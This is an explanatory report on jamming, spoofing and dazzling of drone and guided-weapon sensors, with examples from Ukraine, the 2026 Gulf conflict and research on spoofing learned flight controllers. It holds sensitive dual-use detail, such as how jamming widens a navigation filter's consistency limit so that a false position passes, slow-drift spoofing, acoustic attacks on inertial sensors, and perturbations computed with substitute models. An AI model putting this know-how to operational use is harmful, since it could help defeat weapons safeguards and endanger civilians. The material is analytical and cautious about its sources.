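# Spoofing and jamming of the sensors and navigation inputs of learned military systems

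## How sensors feed learned components, and how their inputs are falsified

Jamming and spoofing attack a machine through the signals its sensors receive. Jamming transmits energy that covers the wanted signal, so the receiver loses it or measures it badly. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Dazzling is a related attack on cameras and infrared sensors, in which a laser or another bright source saturates part of the image, so the pixels there stay at their maximum value and record nothing useful. Armed forces have jammed and spoofed radio and radar since the Second World War, and they now do the same to satellite navigation.

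For most of that time, the electronics behind the sensor were conventional signal processing, which engineers build from explicit physical and statistical models. Many drones now also contain learned components, which are fitted to data and are usually neural networks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Smart weapons*, counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision that Ukrainian units already use against targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones. These are a belligerent's figures about its own industry, and they do not measure how well the products work. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes a more limited role for AI. It reports that AI takes over particular functions, such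 as recognising a target or steering the last stretch of the flight, but typically does not find, select and attack a target unaided. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. An attacker therefore usually faces a few networks among a good deal of ordinary signal processing.

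### From antenna and lens to a detected target

The Russian V2U is a fair example of the hardware in a drone that searches for a vehicle behind the front line and then flies into it. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, it carries a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), a good camera, a GPS module, a radio relay and a small Chinese computer built around an NVIDIA Jetson processor. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence inferred from the single GPS module that the designers are probably moving away from satellite navigation because Ukrainian electronic warfare works against it. Both articles rely on the same Ukrainian source, and its claim that the drone navigates by camera is an assumption.

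Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays the Ukrainian ministry's account of how a long-range drone navigates and attacks. In that account, software compares the camera's view of roads, rivers and landscape contours with satellite images the crew loaded beforehand, and works out the drone's position from the match. Near the target, software analyses the live video to identify military equipment, and the onboard computer takes over the steering for the final approach. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on the target.

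A receiver for the global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which are GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, picks up signals that have travelled thousands of kilometres and arrive extremely weak. It holds a copy of the code that each satellite transmits and slides the copy along the incoming signal until the two line up, which gives the arrival time and so the distance to that satellite. Distances to four satellites fix the receiver's position and clock. Because the signal is so weak, a modest transmitter on the ground can deny it over a wide area, as Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues point out in their review of small civilian drones, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026). The size of that area depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the satellite's. The processing at this stage is conventional,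 and learned components play a minor part. Researchers have trained models to recognise jamming or spoofing from features of the received signal. Sharifi and colleagues consider these models promising, but short of representative training data and demanding for a small drone's processor.

Radar and lidar emit pulses and measure the reflections. A conventional radar uses a matched filter to compare the returned signal with the emitted one, and declares a detection when the result exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept. A learned component may then take the radar image or lidar point cloud and classify the objects in it. Software that does this, with or without a neural network, is called automatic target recognition.

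A camera's lens focuses light onto an array of pixels, and conventional software then searches the image for edges, a hot spot or a match with a stored picture of the target. Neural networks have taken over more of this step than of any other. A classifier assigns a whole image to one of a list of classes. A detector marks boxes in the image and gives each box a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Designers train a detector on many images in which people have marked the objects, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its boxes agree with the human ones. The Ukrainian ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million such frames from the battlefield. The ministry says the platform detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment that appears in a command system's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds for each piece. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate and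 no result for video that an enemy has tampered with.

The networks used in flight are smaller. According to CSIS, companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. CSIS reports that recognition range averages about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and reaches 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

A downstream program typically passes every box above some confidence, say 0.5, to the tracker. The network computes that confidence from the same pixels as the box, so the score is not independent evidence that the light came from a real vehicle. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the boxes it scores at 0.9 are correct. Engineers measure calibration on data resembling the training data, and it may not hold on a jammed or dazzled image, where a network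 can still give high scores because ordinary training doesn't teach it to lower them.

### The navigation filter

The drone also needs its position, velocity and orientation many times a second, and no single sensor supplies all of them reliably. The usual conventional solution is the Kalman filter, which combines an imperfect prediction with imperfect measurements. *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from the developers of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, explains it without mathematics. The article describes the first version of ArduPilot's filter, which the developers have since removed from the software, but the current versions build on it.

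The filter starts with a prediction. It adds up the rotations measured by gyroscopes to get orientation, the accelerations measured by accelerometers to get velocity, and the velocity to get position. The error of this method, called inertial navigation, grows with time. With a small drone's sensors, it works for only a few seconds, by ArduPilot's estimate, before the errors become too large. The filter therefore tracks the uncertainty of its estimate and increases it at each prediction.

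When a satellite fix arrives, the filter subtracts the predicted position from the measured one to get a difference called the innovation. It then corrects its estimate by a share of the innovation and lowers its uncertainty. The share is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the error that engineers have assumed for the sensor. Because the filter tracks how errors in different quantities are correlated, a position fix also adjusts velocity, orientation and the estimated bias of the gyroscopes. This helps in normal flight, but under spoofing a false position also disturbs quantities that the attacker did not falsify directly.

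The filter uses a measurement only if it passes a consistency test, which rejects it when the innovation, its difference from the filter's prediction, is too large. The limit is usually set in standard deviations, so a setting of 3 rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the prediction. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* expresses the test as a ratio. The filter uses the measurement if the ratio is below 1 and rejects it if the ratio is above 1. With good sensors, the ratio typically stays under 0.3 in flight, so an attacker can push it above its normal range without the filter rejecting the measurement, as long as it stays below 1.

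When the predicted position becomes less certain, the test accepts larger errors in the satellite fix, as an invented example shows. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the fix one of 1.5 metres. The root of the sum of their squares is 2.5 metres, and the limit is three times that, 7.5 metres. An error of 3 metres passes the test and a sudden jump of 50 metres fails. If a jammer blocks the satellite signal until the prediction's standard deviation has grown to 40 metres, the limit rises to about 120 metres and the 50-metre jump passes.

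A navigation filter cannot keep rejecting every fix that contradicts its estimate, because the estimate itself may have drifted and the filter would then stay lost. The filter that ArduPilot describes ignores a jump in satellite position at first but accepts it if it persists. PX4, another open-source autopilot, offers two modes. The default mode is designed on the assumption that satellite navigation is generally reliable and will come back, so after a long disagreement the filter resets itself to the satellite position if it has no other source of position. The other mode, for flights where the operator expects to lose satellite navigation, avoids the reset as long as another source of position or velocity remains. If an operator switches satellite navigation on in mid-flight while the data are false, the default mode moves the drone's estimate to the false position, which the developers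 call potentially dangerous. Neither mode can detect false data at start-up, because there is nothing yet to compare them with, so an operator has to notice the wrong position on the map.

PX4 also checks the quality of satellite data before using them. The requirements, which must be met for ten seconds by default, include at least six satellites and a reported horizontal error below 3 metres. These checks can detect a poor signal, but they do not test where the signal came from, so a strong, clean counterfeit could pass them.

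Learned components mostly supply measurements in this step. A network may find landmarks in the camera image while a conventional filter makes the estimate. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone built this way. A network marks which pixels belong to the racing gates, and a model of the drone's own motion, together with the known size and position of the gates, turns those pixels into a position. The ministry's phrase for map matching, "computer vision algorithms", could refer to either a network or older correlation methods for comparing the camera image with the map.

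### Control

The last step turns the estimate into motor commands. A conventional autopilot does this in stages, using the position error to compute the velocity it needs, the velocity to compute a tilt, the tilt to compute a rate of rotation, and the rate to compute the thrust of each motor. Each stage has a formula and a few constants that an engineer can inspect.

A neural network can replace a drone's entire conventional controller. PX4's *Neural Networks* documents an experimental module that takes 15 numbers (three for the distance to the goal in each direction, six for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation) and outputs the force for each of four motors. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), the paper behind the module, stresses how small such a network has to be to fit on the flight controller's chip. Engineers train these controllers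 by reinforcement learning. A simulated drone flies repeatedly, a formula scores each flight, and the training procedure changes the network to raise the score. The resulting network is called a policy.

In April 2025, a racing drone flown by a neural network won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in which it faced three human world champions. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and sends motor commands 500 times a second. Bahnam and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation, varying the drone's physical properties, in most cases by 40 percent or more, so that it could handle differences between the simulated drone and the real one. Simulated lap times matched real ones well, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the errors in vision-based position estimation that caused some real crashes.

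That last finding bears directly on spoofing, although it comes from a race in which no opponent tampered with anything. Training of this kind makes a policy more robust when a drone is heavier or weaker than expected, but helps little when the position estimate is wrong. None of the PX4 module's 15 inputs gives the uncertainty of the position or the health of the satellite signal. If the navigation filter accepts a false position, the first three inputs contain the error, which looks like any other distance to the goal. A conventional controller would fly to the same wrong place, but the network's behavior is harder to predict when the false numbers form a combination that did not occur in training.

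Some learned controllers combine more of the steps from sensing to control in one network. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) covers policies that both avoid obstacles and steer toward a goal, so a false position enters the same network as the obstacle data.

### Lost input and false input

PX4's documentation describes two kinds of faulty measurement: those that fail to arrive, and those whose innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted values) is too large. Software can detect and respond to both. But if a false measurement stays within the limit of the consistency test, the filter treats it as an ordinary measurement. The difference between losing an input and receiving a false one matters throughout this subject, because a system that detects a loss can at least switch to an alternative.

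Drones differ in what they do after losing an input. Sharifi and colleagues report that a commercial drone that loses its satellite fix or radio link usually hovers, tries to return home or makes an emergency landing. Returning home without satellite navigation may fail, and hovering within range of an enemy exposes the drone to another attack. A military drone with a camera and a lock on its target can continue instead, which is the Ukrainian ministry's stated reason for fitting such modules. The racing drone tolerated losing half its images to corruption. These remedies work only if something detects the loss.

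Satellite spoofing is harder to notice when the attacker is skilled. A crude spoofer abruptly overpowers the real signal, and the receiver shows a jump in power, a jump in position or a loss of lock. A more careful spoofer first imitates the real signals and then shifts them slowly, so that the drone drifts off its route without an obvious warning. Even a careful spoofer must get past the autopilot's own checks, which restricts the false positions he can feed in, according to the work on GPS spoofing of learned navigation.

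Inertial sensors receive no outside signals, but they are small mechanical devices, and sound at their resonant frequency can make them register accelerations that never happened. Sharifi and colleagues cite experiments that achieved this with readily available audio equipment. The attack deserves more attention than its short range suggests, because PX4's filter uses inertial data only for prediction. It checks every other measurement against that prediction but does not check the inertial data. An autopilot with several inertial sensors can run several filters and choose the most consistent, which should catch a fault in one sensor, but two sensors of the same type might well respond to the same sound.

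An attacker with access to a camera's video stream can alter or insert frames. Without that access, the attacker has to change the scene, with a printed pattern, projected light or a decoy. Radio jamming can help in both cases by cutting off the operator who would have seen that something was wrong with the picture.

Losing sensor data and receiving false data can be hard to separate, particularly when a neural network processes the sensor's output. A GNSS receiver under moderate jamming may keep reporting a position, but a less accurate one. A dazzled camera still delivers an image of the correct size at the correct time, with a white patch in it. If the patch hides a vehicle, the detector returns no box there, just as it would for an empty road. The lost data therefore produces a false output, unless a separate check measures how much of the image is saturated. A conventional tracker can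 make the same mistake, but it often keeps quantities such as signal strength that reveal the damage, which a bare list of boxes does not include.

### Attacking the sensor and attacking the model

The attacks described so far interfere with a measurement. An attacker can also target the network itself with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input, often small, that is computed to make a particular model give a wrong answer. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, so he can calculate how its output responds to each pixel and alter the pixels in the direction that does the most harm. In a black-box attack, he lacks the parameters and has to rely on observing the model's outputs for given inputs, or on a substitute model that he hopes will make the same mistakes.

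Attacking a sensor requires different knowledge from attacking the model that processes its data. To jam a receiver, an attacker needs its frequency band, enough power and a rough idea of where it is. To spoof it, the attacker also needs the signal format, which is public and unencrypted for civilian GPS, and some control over timing. To dazzle a camera, the attacker needs a line of sight and a wavelength that the sensor responds to. For all three attacks, it hardly matters which network processes the data. To perturb a model's input, the attacker needs to know the model or have a good stand-in for it, and needs a way to get the computed change into the sensor from a distance, at an angle and in light that the attacker does not control.

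It is disputed whether anyone could carry out such attacks in war. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND examined attacks that hide objects from detection for the US Department of Defense. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they judged many of these attacks infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge and impractical means of delivery. Older methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective. The key findings RAND published with the report add that combining several kinds of sensor lowers the risk further. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) takes the same view of academic attacks, but it cites Zhang and colleagues, so its support is not fully independent.

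By contrast, DARPA, the US military's research agency, judges that published attacks need "progressively less knowledge" of the system and do increasingly well against defences, according to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since an attack can need less knowledge than before and still be impractical from a trench. Zhang and colleagues also considered only attacks that hide objects, so their conclusion does not cover false targets or false positions fed to a controller.

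Ukrainian practice makes adversarial perturbations harder to use in some ways and easier in others. According to CSIS, companies encrypt their onboard software and retrain small models often, and either measure would spoil a perturbation computed against an earlier version. The same companies save money by building on open-source vision models. An attacker can download those models too, and a substitute that shares its origin with the target is the best kind for computing a perturbation.

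The separation is not absolute, because an attacker can use a laser or a radio transmitter to deliver a signal shaped against a type of model. He then needs both sorts of knowledge, and a comparison with plain noise of the same power would show how much of the effect comes from the shaping.

### What to ask of a reported attack

Reports that someone has fooled a drone or its software differ so much that four questions are needed before one can compare them.

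A false radio signal has to get through the receiver, the quality checks and the filter before it can affect the controller. A researcher who directly edits the position input of a simulated controller skips all three, so the result is an upper limit on what a transmitter could do.

A threshold on signal quality, a consistency test, a comparison with another sensor or a person watching the video may detect a falsified input, or it may go undetected. Sharifi and colleagues warn that comparison between sensors fails when an attacker falsifies several of them to agree with each other, so the number of sensors is by itself a poor measure of safety.

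Attacks differ in how they make a system fail. An operator can see the failure when a drone loses its position fix and lands, but not when it flies steadily to the wrong place. A detector can miss a real vehicle or report one that does not exist, and an attack that causes the first error may be useless for causing the second.

The evidence often comes from civilian driving models, simulators or laboratory benches, and seldom from fielded weapons. Sharifi and colleagues considered civilian drones under 55 pounds, most of which rely on GPS alone. A military drone with an encrypted receiver and map matching is a different problem for an attacker. The PX4 documentation describes how the software should behave, not how it performed in a trial under attack. Reports from Ukraine cover real systems and real jamming, but their figures come from ministries and manufacturers and hardly ever include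 a comparison flight without jamming.

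## Satellite-guided weapons under jamming and spoofing in Ukraine

The guided shells, rockets and bombs that Western countries gave Ukraine contain little or no machine learning, so their performance shows how jamming affects conventional navigation alone. Most carry a GPS receiver, inertial sensors and a filter that combines the two. The crew loads the target's coordinates before firing, the filter estimates the weapon's position in flight, and the fins steer it toward the coordinates. These weapons generally have no sensor that detects the target, so an error in the estimated position makes them miss by about the same distance.

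### Shells, rockets, bombs and small drones

Excalibur, a 155 mm artillery shell developed in the 1990s, has the best-documented decline in performance. In a 2014 trial in Arizona, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, estimated its reliability at 97 percent. That figure measures how often the shell works as designed, not how often it hits a target protected by a jammer.

Ukrainian crews fired nearly 3,000 shells from M777 howitzers on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and their hit rate fell from 55 percent in January to 6 percent in August, according to Kyiv Post's summary of figures in The New York Times. The figures come from confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post revealed in May 2024. The Times reported on them a day later in an article that The Japan Times (2024) carried. Its reporter saw one of two reports and heard the other described.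 The Washington Post gives a similar fall, from over 50 percent to under 10, and adds the study's caution that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that observers did not see where many of them landed. The cost of each hit rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, while the hit rate fell ninefold, so the two series probably rest on different counts.

Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a US congressional subcommittee that the fall was from 70 percent to 6 percent over six weeks. He credited the example to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Defense One (2024) quoted him that month as saying the fall took "a few months", which fits the Ukrainian data better.

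Jamming may not explain all of Excalibur's decline in effectiveness. The shell needs time-consuming calculations before each shot, and Kyiv Post suggests that crews who skipped steps would have missed more often. Neither newspaper reported how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

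HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, fires GPS-guided GMLRS rockets. One Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. The same article reports that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could push them 50 feet (15 metres) or more off target. A rocket that lands that far off target will not damage a pontoon bridge, but it may still damage an ammunition depot.

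The Ukrainian documents did not assess these rockets. Ukraine's armed forces later gave RUSI hit rates for them, which Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports as nearly 70 percent in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023–2024 and often about 8 percent in 2025. RUSI's researchers count electronic warfare as a significant factor in the decline, but Russian air defences also became better at shooting the rockets down, and Ukrainian crews struggled to establish exact target coordinates. The summary does not state how much of the decline was due to electronic warfare.

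JDAM is a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Ukrainian aircraft first used it in February 2023, and within weeks the bombs were missing by between 65 feet (20 metres) and three-quarters of a mile (1.2 kilometres). The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved kits in May. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and hit rates were lowest in July. More than 60 percent of the bombs still hit for much of the year, which makes JDAM the clearest case of a weapon that recovered after an update.

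Ukraine received the American GBU-39 bomb in November 2023, and nearly 90 percent of those dropped hit their targets. The Ukrainian assessment attributes this to the bomb's small surface area, which makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That would explain why fewer bombs were shot down, but not why jamming had so little effect. The ground-launched version, which puts the same bomb on a rocket, did badly. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, blamed the failure of a weapon he did not name on jamming and on tactical and logistical problems. Other experts took that weapon to be the ground-launched GBU-39.

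The figures for small drones are even less reliable. RUSI's Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. That total covers losses from every cause, and the EurAsian Times' *Russia ‘Smashing’ 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day* quotes their view that navigational interference contributed to it. The analyst Patton Rogers thought the figures were likely too high, according to UAS Vision. Col. Ivan Pavlenko of Ukraine's Joint Staff put the figure for GPS spoofing alone at nearly 100 drones, in a talk that Kyiv Post reported.

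### Why a small jammer can cover the signal

A GPS satellite's civilian signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), so the antenna collects less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt.

Suppose a 10-watt jammer stands 10 kilometres away with nothing in between, and both antennas work equally well in all directions. Ten watts is +40 dBm. The loss over distance in free space, with distance in kilometres and frequency in megahertz, is

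loss = 32.45 + 20 log₁₀(distance) + 20 log₁₀(frequency)

Over 10 km at GPS's main civilian frequency of 1,575 MHz, the free-space path loss is 32.45 + 20 + 63.95 = 116.4 dB. The signal from a jammer radiating 10 watts (40 dBm) therefore reaches the receiver at 40 − 116.4 = −76.4 dBm. The satellite signal arrives at −128.5 dBm, so the jamming is about 52 dB, or some 160,000 times, stronger.

The receiver recovers much of this by multiplying the incoming signal by its copy of the satellite's code. This concentrates the satellite's signal in a narrow band, while the jamming, which does not match the code, stays spread over a wide one. The gain depends on the ratio of the code's rate (1.023 million steps a second) to the message's rate (50 bits a second) and is about 43 dB for the civilian signal. An ordinary receiver needs the signal to be roughly 10 dB above the remaining jamming to keep tracking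 it.

Terrain can weaken the jamming signal further, by about 6 dB if a ridge just touches the line of sight, and a receiver deep in the ridge's shadow may see a reduction of 20 dB or more. This helps a truck or a low drone, but a shell or bomb falling from several kilometres up usually has a clear line of sight to the jammer. Antenna nulling, which reduces the antenna's sensitivity in the jammer's direction, might remove 30 dB. The table applies these round figures to the 10-watt jammer and to a 10-kilowatt one at 30 kilometres.

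| Case | Jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver | After 43 dB of processing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 W at 10 km, open view | 52 dB | jamming 9 dB above the signal |
| 10 W at 10 km, 20 dB of terrain loss | 32 dB | signal 11 dB above the jamming |
| 10 W at 10 km, 30 dB null | 22 dB | signal 21 dB above the jamming |
| 10 kW at 30 km, open view | 73 dB | jamming 30 dB above the signal |
| 10 kW at 30 km, 30 dB null | 43 dB | about equal |

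The larger jammer matches the published figures for Russia's R-330Zh Zhitel, which RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* gives as 10 kilowatts and a range of up to 30 kilometres. The article estimates a received jamming power of −53 to −56 dBm, which agrees with the table, but misprints the transmitter's 10 kilowatts as −70 dBm instead of +70 dBm. Against such a transmitter, a weapon needs both the code and a good antenna, plus some help from distance or terrain.

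Jamming at high power has drawbacks for the jammer. Ukrainian specialists can locate a strong transmitter and pass its coordinates to the artillery, and The Washington Post reports that Ukrainian units have attacked known jammers with drones before firing HIMARS. Strong jamming also disrupts Russia's own forces, because its GLONASS satellites transmit some signals similar to those of GPS.

### What inertial navigation can cover

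When a weapon loses the satellite signal, it relies on inertial navigation. An accelerometer with a constant error, or bias, of one thousandth of g is off by 0.0098 metres per second squared. Because the computer integrates acceleration twice to get position, the position error is half the bias times the square of the time. The error is about 2 metres after 20 seconds, 18 metres after 60 and 71 metres after 120.

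Jamming only the last 20 seconds of a weapon's flight causes little error from drift, but jamming the whole flight can make it miss a small target. The actual drift depends on the sensors and on the navigation filter, which can estimate the sensor bias and subtract it while good fixes are still arriving. An error of half a metre per second in the starting velocity also adds 30 metres of position error in a minute.

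The US Air Force's specification for JDAM, which Kyiv Post quotes, allows a circular error probable (the radius within which half the bombs should land) of 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres without it. The 30-metre figure applies to flights of up to 100 seconds, provided that the aircraft hands over a position and velocity of GPS quality. A constant accelerometer bias of about 0.6 thousandths of g would produce a 30-metre error over 100 seconds.

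Ukraine's bombs often flew under worse conditions. RUSI gives the extended-range version a reach of 80 kilometres, which would take a bomb gliding at 300 metres a second more than four minutes to cover. Over that time, a constant acceleration error of one thousandth of g would put the bomb about 350 metres off. It is also unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft could give the bomb the data it needs for its more jam-resistant GPS mode. A miss of 20 metres is therefore roughly what inertial fallback should produce. The misses of more than a kilometre would require a longer loss of signal, a poor handover from the aircraft, wrong target coordinates or a false position that the filter accepted. The published accounts don't establish which of these was the cause.

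Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile launched from aircraft, can correct its drift without satellites. Senior Ukrainian officers told The Washington Post that it was less susceptible to jamming because it has two systems besides satellite navigation, one of which compares the terrain below with a stored map. Each match gives the navigation filter a new position and resets the error before it grows large. If a match came every minute and also corrected velocity, the bias in the example would never add more than about 18 metres of error. GPS jamming does not disrupt map matching, though the method has other weaknesses.

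The officers gave no hit rate for Storm Shadow, so the comparison with Excalibur is based on their judgement and on the physics. A missile that navigates well can also still be shot down. According to Militarnyi, Ukrainian officers told RUSI's researchers that Russian forces often intercept more than half of the Storm Shadows and similar high-value weapons in an attack.

### Antennas, encryption and authentication

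A controlled-reception antenna has several elements a short distance apart, so jamming from one direction reaches each element at a slightly different moment. The electronics adjust the elements' signals and add them so that the jamming cancels out, which creates a null in that direction. An antenna with N elements can form up to N − 1 independent nulls, so four elements can cancel three jammers in well-separated directions.

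More jammers than nulls will overwhelm the antenna. A null also blocks any satellite in the same part of the sky, though a receiver usually receives signals from more than the four satellites it needs. Simple versions of these antennas suppress whatever arrives with the most power, so they may not suppress a counterfeit signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one, because both are below the receiver's background noise. A more complex receiver can check for spoofing by testing whether all its satellite signals seem to come from one direction.

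Encrypted military signals prevent ordinary spoofing, because an attacker without the key cannot generate the code. The US armed forces fitted JDAM kits with receivers for these signals in the early 2000s, according to RUSI. The military codes also run faster than the civilian one, which adds roughly 7 to 10 dB of processing gain. An electronic warfare specialist told RUSI that a powerful enough jammer can still drown out the signal. He said an attacker can also receive the genuine encrypted signal, amplify it and retransmit it. The detour through the attacker's antenna delays the signal, so the receiver calculates a wrong position. RUSI adds that the attacker might also modify the signal, but calls this hypothetical.

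Hunt (2026) reports in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that civilian receivers gained some protection in 2025, when Europe's Galileo system began to offer authentication of its data. The satellite sends a cryptographic proof with its message, so a receiver can detect altered orbit or clock data. The proof does not cover the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can therefore still shift the calculated position by recording an authentic signal and replaying it with a delay, unless the receiver has an independent clock accurate enough to detect the delay. Authentication also does not protect against jamming.

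### Late 2026: glide bombs and Shaheds

By 2026 Ukraine was also jamming Russian weapons, and Russia was improving their antennas. Ukraine's Night Watch unit found controlled-reception antennas on Russian drones and missiles at the end of 2024, according to Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting. The unit and the maker of its Lima jamming system spent three months developing a response. Russia then increased the number of elements in its antennas from 4 to 8, then 16, and now 32.

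Some independent evidence suggests that the antennas work. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports that journalists at Texty.org.ua studied satellite images of craters left by Russian glide bombs. Near Selydove in 2025, bombs hit the strips of woodland where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as they would have if scattered at random. Near Mala Tokmachka in 2026, they did so between nearly 2 and about 3.5 times as often. The journalists attribute the improvement to 16-element antennas. However, the two samples come from different places as well as different years, and intended targets can't be determined from craters, so the increase could also come from crews targeting woodland more often. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which the journalists think may be due to better Ukrainian jamming.

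Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. Many were Shaheds, slow propeller-driven drones that fly into fixed targets. Dagens PS's *32 antenner gör Putins mördarrobotar omöjliga att störa ut* reports that Ukrainian technicians found a 32-element antenna on one that had flown over Kyiv. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia's 2026 order for the Kometa family of antennas, which are used on bombs and missiles as well as drones, exceeds 100,000.

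Jamming with noise alone leaves a Shahed on inertial navigation, heading roughly for its target. Over ten minutes, an accelerometer bias of one thousandth of g would shift it by about 1.8 kilometres, which may still put it inside a large city. Spoofing gives the defender some control over where the drone goes, because the autopilot steers by the false position. Fly Group Ukraine told TechRadar, which Dagens PS cites, that its technology turns drones away from cities this way while they continue to navigate as if toward the target. The developer was describing its own product, and the account includes no success rate.

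Night Watch officers say Lima destroyed a hypersonic Kinzhal missile in November 2025 by sending it a false signal, which made it turn and break up under the stress. They also say Lima caused two ballistic missiles to fall into the Dnipro in 2026. Western and Ukrainian air-defence experts told the Journal that a system like Lima can foil ballistic missiles. Ukraine won't disclose how many losses it attributes to electronic warfare, and a missile that breaks up because of spoofing can look much like one that failed on its own. Interference can also divert a weapon onto civilians, and officers admit that Lima sometimes disrupts Ukraine's own drones.

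### The 2026 war with Iran

Interference spread to the Gulf within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Ships' displays showed them at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships that day. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 incidents on 655 vessels up to 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours. The firms evidently count differently, but both recorded a rapid rise. Windward counted more than 1,650 vessels on 7 March, according to *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz has become a major* (The Indian Express). The article adds that no government had confirmed who was responsible, though suspicion fell on Iran. The problem continued in November, when *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026)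 reported that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

These counts are good evidence of how far interference reaches but weak evidence of its effect on weapons, because analysts detect it from positions broadcast by merchant ships, which use civilian receivers and were not the intended targets. No hit-rate data comparable to Ukraine's has been published for guided weapons in the Gulf.

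Jamming and spoofing also influence what armed forces choose to build. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* recounts a UN News interview in which Federico Mantellassi of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said that jamming and spoofing have become one of the key justifications for putting AI into weapons, because AI could let a drone keep navigating and selecting targets after it loses its radio link.

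## False satellite positions fed to a learned flight controller

A counterfeit GPS signal can steer a drone that has no learned components. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas took over a small civilian drone in flight this way, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a notice from WNCG, the university's wireless research group. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys describe one test in which a transmitter half a mile (800 metres) away made the drone's GPS receiver report that it was rising straight up. The autopilot corrected for the false climb by flying the drone downward.

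The University of Texas's first GPS spoofing tests, at White Sands Missile Range, favoured the attacker. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2012) describes them as a takeover of an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". An encrypted receiver or a controlled-reception antenna would have made the takeover much harder. The university also owned the drone, so the team presumably knew where it was, whereas a real attacker would have to track it by radar or by eye. One motive for the project was Iran's claim to have captured an American spy drone by spoofing in 2011, which *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (University of Texas at Austin) treats as unproven. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) later presented the work on capturing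 and steering a drone, using a simplified model of how the drone responds.

### Why a policy can turn a small bias into a different manoeuvre

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* describes an attack by a Korea University team on a drone whose policy steers it toward a goal while avoiding obstacles. The policy receives a depth image, in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest object in that direction, along with the distance to the goal and the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. It outputs a speed and a change of heading ten times a second.

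The operator sets the goal before the flight, and the autopilot's navigation filter supplies the current position. Software uses the two to calculate the distance and angle to the goal, so an error in the current position changes both. The network's first layers compress the depth image into a short list of features, and the distance and angle are added to that list just before the layers that choose the action. The Korean team argues that adding them this late gives them a large influence on the output, and that they are much easier to falsify than thousands of depth pixels.

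The policy needs the distance to the goal because the depth image does not show whether the goal is in front of an obstacle or behind it. In an invented example, a wall stands 20 metres ahead. The drone should fly straight on and stop if the goal is 18 metres ahead, but go around the wall if the goal is 22 metres ahead. The depth image is the same in both cases, so a position error of 4 metres along the line of flight is enough to call for the other manoeuvre. The Korean team did not measure how abruptly its policy switches between the two.

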